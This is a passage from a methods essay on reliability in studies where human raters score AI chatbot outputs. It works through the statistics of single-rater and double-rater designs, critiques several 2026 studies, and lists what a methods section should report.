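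The assumption that the clinician makes mistakes equally often with both chatbots is harder to check, because the overlap sample has only about 50 replies from each. The clinician flagged about 34 of the first chatbot's 500 replies and 73 of the second's. If 5% of each chatbot's replies were in fact unsafe, the clinician must have cleared 97% of the first chatbot's safe replies but only 89% of the second's. About 53 of the second chatbot's 73 flags would then be false alarms, compared with 13 if 15% of its replies were unsafe.

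After the clinician finishes, another clinician can easily test this by scoring 40 of the second chatbot's flagged replies without knowing the first verdicts. An accurate clinician would confirm about 11 of them if the chatbots were equally safe, and about 33 if the second chatbot was three times as bad.

Both chatbots could also be unsafe 15% of the time, with the clinician missing most of the first one's unsafe replies. To check for this, the researchers can mix in 40 of the first chatbot's replies that the clinician passed. About five would be unsafe if the clinician had missed that many, and probably none otherwise. Rating all 80 replies takes about five hours. The extra clinician should not have attended the calibration session, since attendees might share the first clinician's prejudice about a chatbot's style.

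One clinician may therefore continue rating the replies in this study, in random order, if the purpose is to find out which chatbot gives unsafe advice more often.

### Whether the study can show that a harm is absent

Suppose the researchers want to say that one chatbot never recommends a lethal combination of drugs, because the clinician found no such reply among its 500. Even if the clinician made no errors, the true rate could be as high as about 3 / 500, or 0.6%, at 95% confidence. If the clinician catches only 80% of such replies, the limit rises to 0.6% / 0.80 = 0.75%.

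A second reader is not the best way to lower it:

| Design for one chatbot | Expert hours | Highest rate compatible with finding none |
|---|---|---|
| One clinician reads 500 replies | 33 | 0.75% |
| Two clinicians read the same 500 | 66 | 0.62% |
| One clinician reads 1,000 | 66 | 0.37% |

The second row assumes that the clinicians' oversights are unrelated. If they overlook the same cases, a second reader helps even less.

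All three limits depend on the 80%, which the overlap sample can't establish because it will probably contain no lethal combinations. The researchers need a specialist to write or find replies that contain them and to mix these into the clinician's work. If the clinician catches 20 out of 20, the true share caught is probably above 86%, and the limit is about 0.7%. The planted replies must include subtle combinations, because a clinician who doesn't know that two drugs interact will miss that combination every time.

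The researchers can report that they found no lethal recommendations in 500 answers and that the rate is probably below 0.7%, but not that the harm is absent. At that rate, a chatbot that answers a million similar questions could give thousands of lethal recommendations.

Ulutaş and Pekmezci (2026), in *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support*, show that double scoring helps little when there are few texts. Two specialists scored three chatbots' answers to 100 textbook cases and found clearly unsafe advice in 2, 4 and 5 answers respectively. Kappa for unsafe advice was 0.78. If each specialist flagged about 11 of the 300 answers, that kappa depends on roughly five disagreements. The 95% interval for the chatbot with two unsafe answers runs from 0.2% to 7.0%, so it could give unsafe advice more often than the one with five. Ulutaş and Pekmezci rightly urge caution about these counts.

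Two details of their design are worth avoiding. The specialists seem to have practised on ten of the 100 cases they later scored, so they would already have discussed some of the answers. The answers also carried the labels "System A", "System B" and "System C". If the labels stayed the same from case to case, a specialist could form an opinion of System B without learning its name. Giving each answer a new random code prevents this.

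### Four published designs

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest to an ideal design in *When support becomes dependence*, which tested whether chatbots encourage emotional dependence more when given their own earlier replies. After practising on a separate set, two raters independently scored all 288 responses in random order, without knowing which chatbot had written each one. Their weighted kappa was 0.80 to 0.84 before any discussion.

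Even here, the result might depend on how the raters resolved their disagreements. They gave different scores to between 27 and 34 responses on each of the three scales, while the number of responses that explicitly encouraged dependence rose by only 12, from 14 of 144 to 26 of 144, when the chatbot could see its own replies. Many disagreements will have concerned milder cases, and some will have cancelled out, but repeating the comparison with each rater's original scores would show whether the result holds. The raters also had to read the conversation to judge a response, so they could sometimes guess which condition it came from.

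In *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026), two English tutors each scored 24 shared essays and 36 that the other did not score. Students had revised the essays with different kinds of AI feedback, and the tutors didn't know which kind each essay had received. This design needed 120 scorings, instead of the 192 needed for both tutors to score every essay. All the scoring took place within a day, which left little time for slow drift, although the tutors' standards could still have shifted during the day.

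Bai and colleagues report an interval for each criterion, as few studies do:

| Criterion | Alpha | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.80 | 0.55 to 0.95 |
| Organization | 0.82 | 0.58 to 0.96 |
| Vocabulary | 0.85 | 0.61 to 1.00 |
| Language use | 0.87 | 0.67 to 1.00 |
| Total score | 0.96 | 0.93 to 0.98 |

The tutors' total scores are clearly reliable enough for one of them to score an essay alone. For content scores, the low end of the reliability range is below even Krippendorff's limit for tentative conclusions. Bai and colleagues used the tutors' scores to validate a language model's, which matched them well on the total (a weighted kappa of 0.88) but less well on content (0.53). It is hard to tell how much of the weaker agreement on content is due to the model and how much to the tutors. If the 24 shared essays were spread evenly, each kind of feedback had only about eight,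 too few to check agreement separately.

Globerson, Keeling and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills*, had more difficulty getting experts to agree. They collected 373 conversations in which people worked on a task with AI teammates, and two education experts rated how well the people resolved conflicts and managed the project. About half the conversations got one expert rating, and about half of those got a second. Kappa was between 0.45 and 0.64, even after several rounds of calibration.

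Globerson and colleagues found that a language model agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, so they used only the model's ratings for their later results. Those results mostly compare ways of running the conversation, and a rater with moderate random error can still detect a large difference between those ways. But the system is also meant to score individual people's skills and give them feedback. Matching experts who often disagree is weak support for that use, and neither one expert nor the model should decide a person's score alone.

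In many recent studies of AI behaviour, a language model codes the whole collection and one person's labels are used to check it. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how 60 language models respond when a user pushes back, does this for one of its measures. Six models coded every transcript, and the codebook's author labelled 198 transcripts to check them. None of the codebook's examples came from those 198, so the check meets the requirement for fresh texts. But if the models agree with the author, this shows only that the codebook conveyed the author's reading to them, and another person might have read the same transcripts differently.

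The study's other measure has better support. Two student assistants trained on the codebook, then they and the author each coded the same 50 transcripts separately. The author then settled the differences, and the study uses the codes from both before and after that step. A second human coder on even 50 of the 198 transcripts would have greatly strengthened the support for the first measure.

### What a methods section should state

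Readers often can't judge a single-rater design because the paper doesn't describe it. McDonald and colleagues reviewed 251 papers and found that 130 did not say how many people had analysed the data, and 85 reported no number of analysts, no agreement coefficient and no attempt to reach agreement. They also criticize the passive voice in methods sections because "the data were coded" doesn't show who coded them. Naming the coefficient matters too, because misconceptions about how the common coefficients behave are widespread, according to *Reliability in Content Analysis*, a response to a survey of 200 content analyses.

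A methods section for a study with one main rater should state:

- who the raters were, who wrote the rubric, and how many texts each person scored
- how many practice rounds and agreement tests took place, including failed ones, and when the rubric last changed
- what level of agreement the researchers required, and whether they chose it beforehand
- how they drew the overlap sample, and how many texts it had from each system
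- the counts of agreements and disagreements before discussion, with a named coefficient and its interval, for each important category
- what the raters knew about the source of each text and about the checks, and in what order they worked
- what the later checks found, in which direction any scores moved, and what the researchers did about it
- whether the analysis used separate, agreed or adjudicated scores
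- how much error it would take to change the main conclusion

Many papers give something closer to this:

> Two clinicians coded a subset of the replies and resolved all disagreements through discussion. Agreement was excellent (94%). One clinician then coded the remaining replies.

A reader can't tell how large the subset was, whether the 94% came before or after the discussion, how many replies were unsafe, or whether anyone checked the later work. With invented results for the checks, an adequate version would be:

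> Clinicians A and B wrote the rubric and practised on 20 extra replies, which we excluded. In their only agreement test, held after the last change to the rubric, they separately scored 100 replies drawn at random, 50 from each chatbot, without knowing which chatbot had written them. Before discussion, both flagged 8 replies as unsafe, and each flagged 3 that the other passed (Cohen's kappa 0.69, 95% interval 0.42 to 0.86). Kappa was 0.73 for the first chatbot and 0.67 for the second, but 50 replies are too few to estimate either well. A scored the other 900 replies in random order over two weeks, with 45 reference items and 80 of A's early replies mixed in unmarked. A flagged 18 of 22 unsafe reference items and passed 22 of 23 safe ones. When rescoring the early replies, A changed three verdicts to unsafe and three to safe. B separately scored 90 of the 900 and disagreed with A on six.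 We analysed A's original scores. A flagged 34 of the first chatbot's 500 replies and 73 of the second's, a difference of 7.8 percentage points (95% interval 4.0 to 11.6). Clinician C, who had not taken part in the calibration, scored 40 of the second chatbot's flagged replies and 40 of the first's passed replies without seeing A's verdicts. C confirmed 32 of the flags and found one unsafe reply that A had passed. We conclude that the second chatbot gives unsafe advice more often. We have not corrected either rate for A's errors, and the study can't rule out rare harms.
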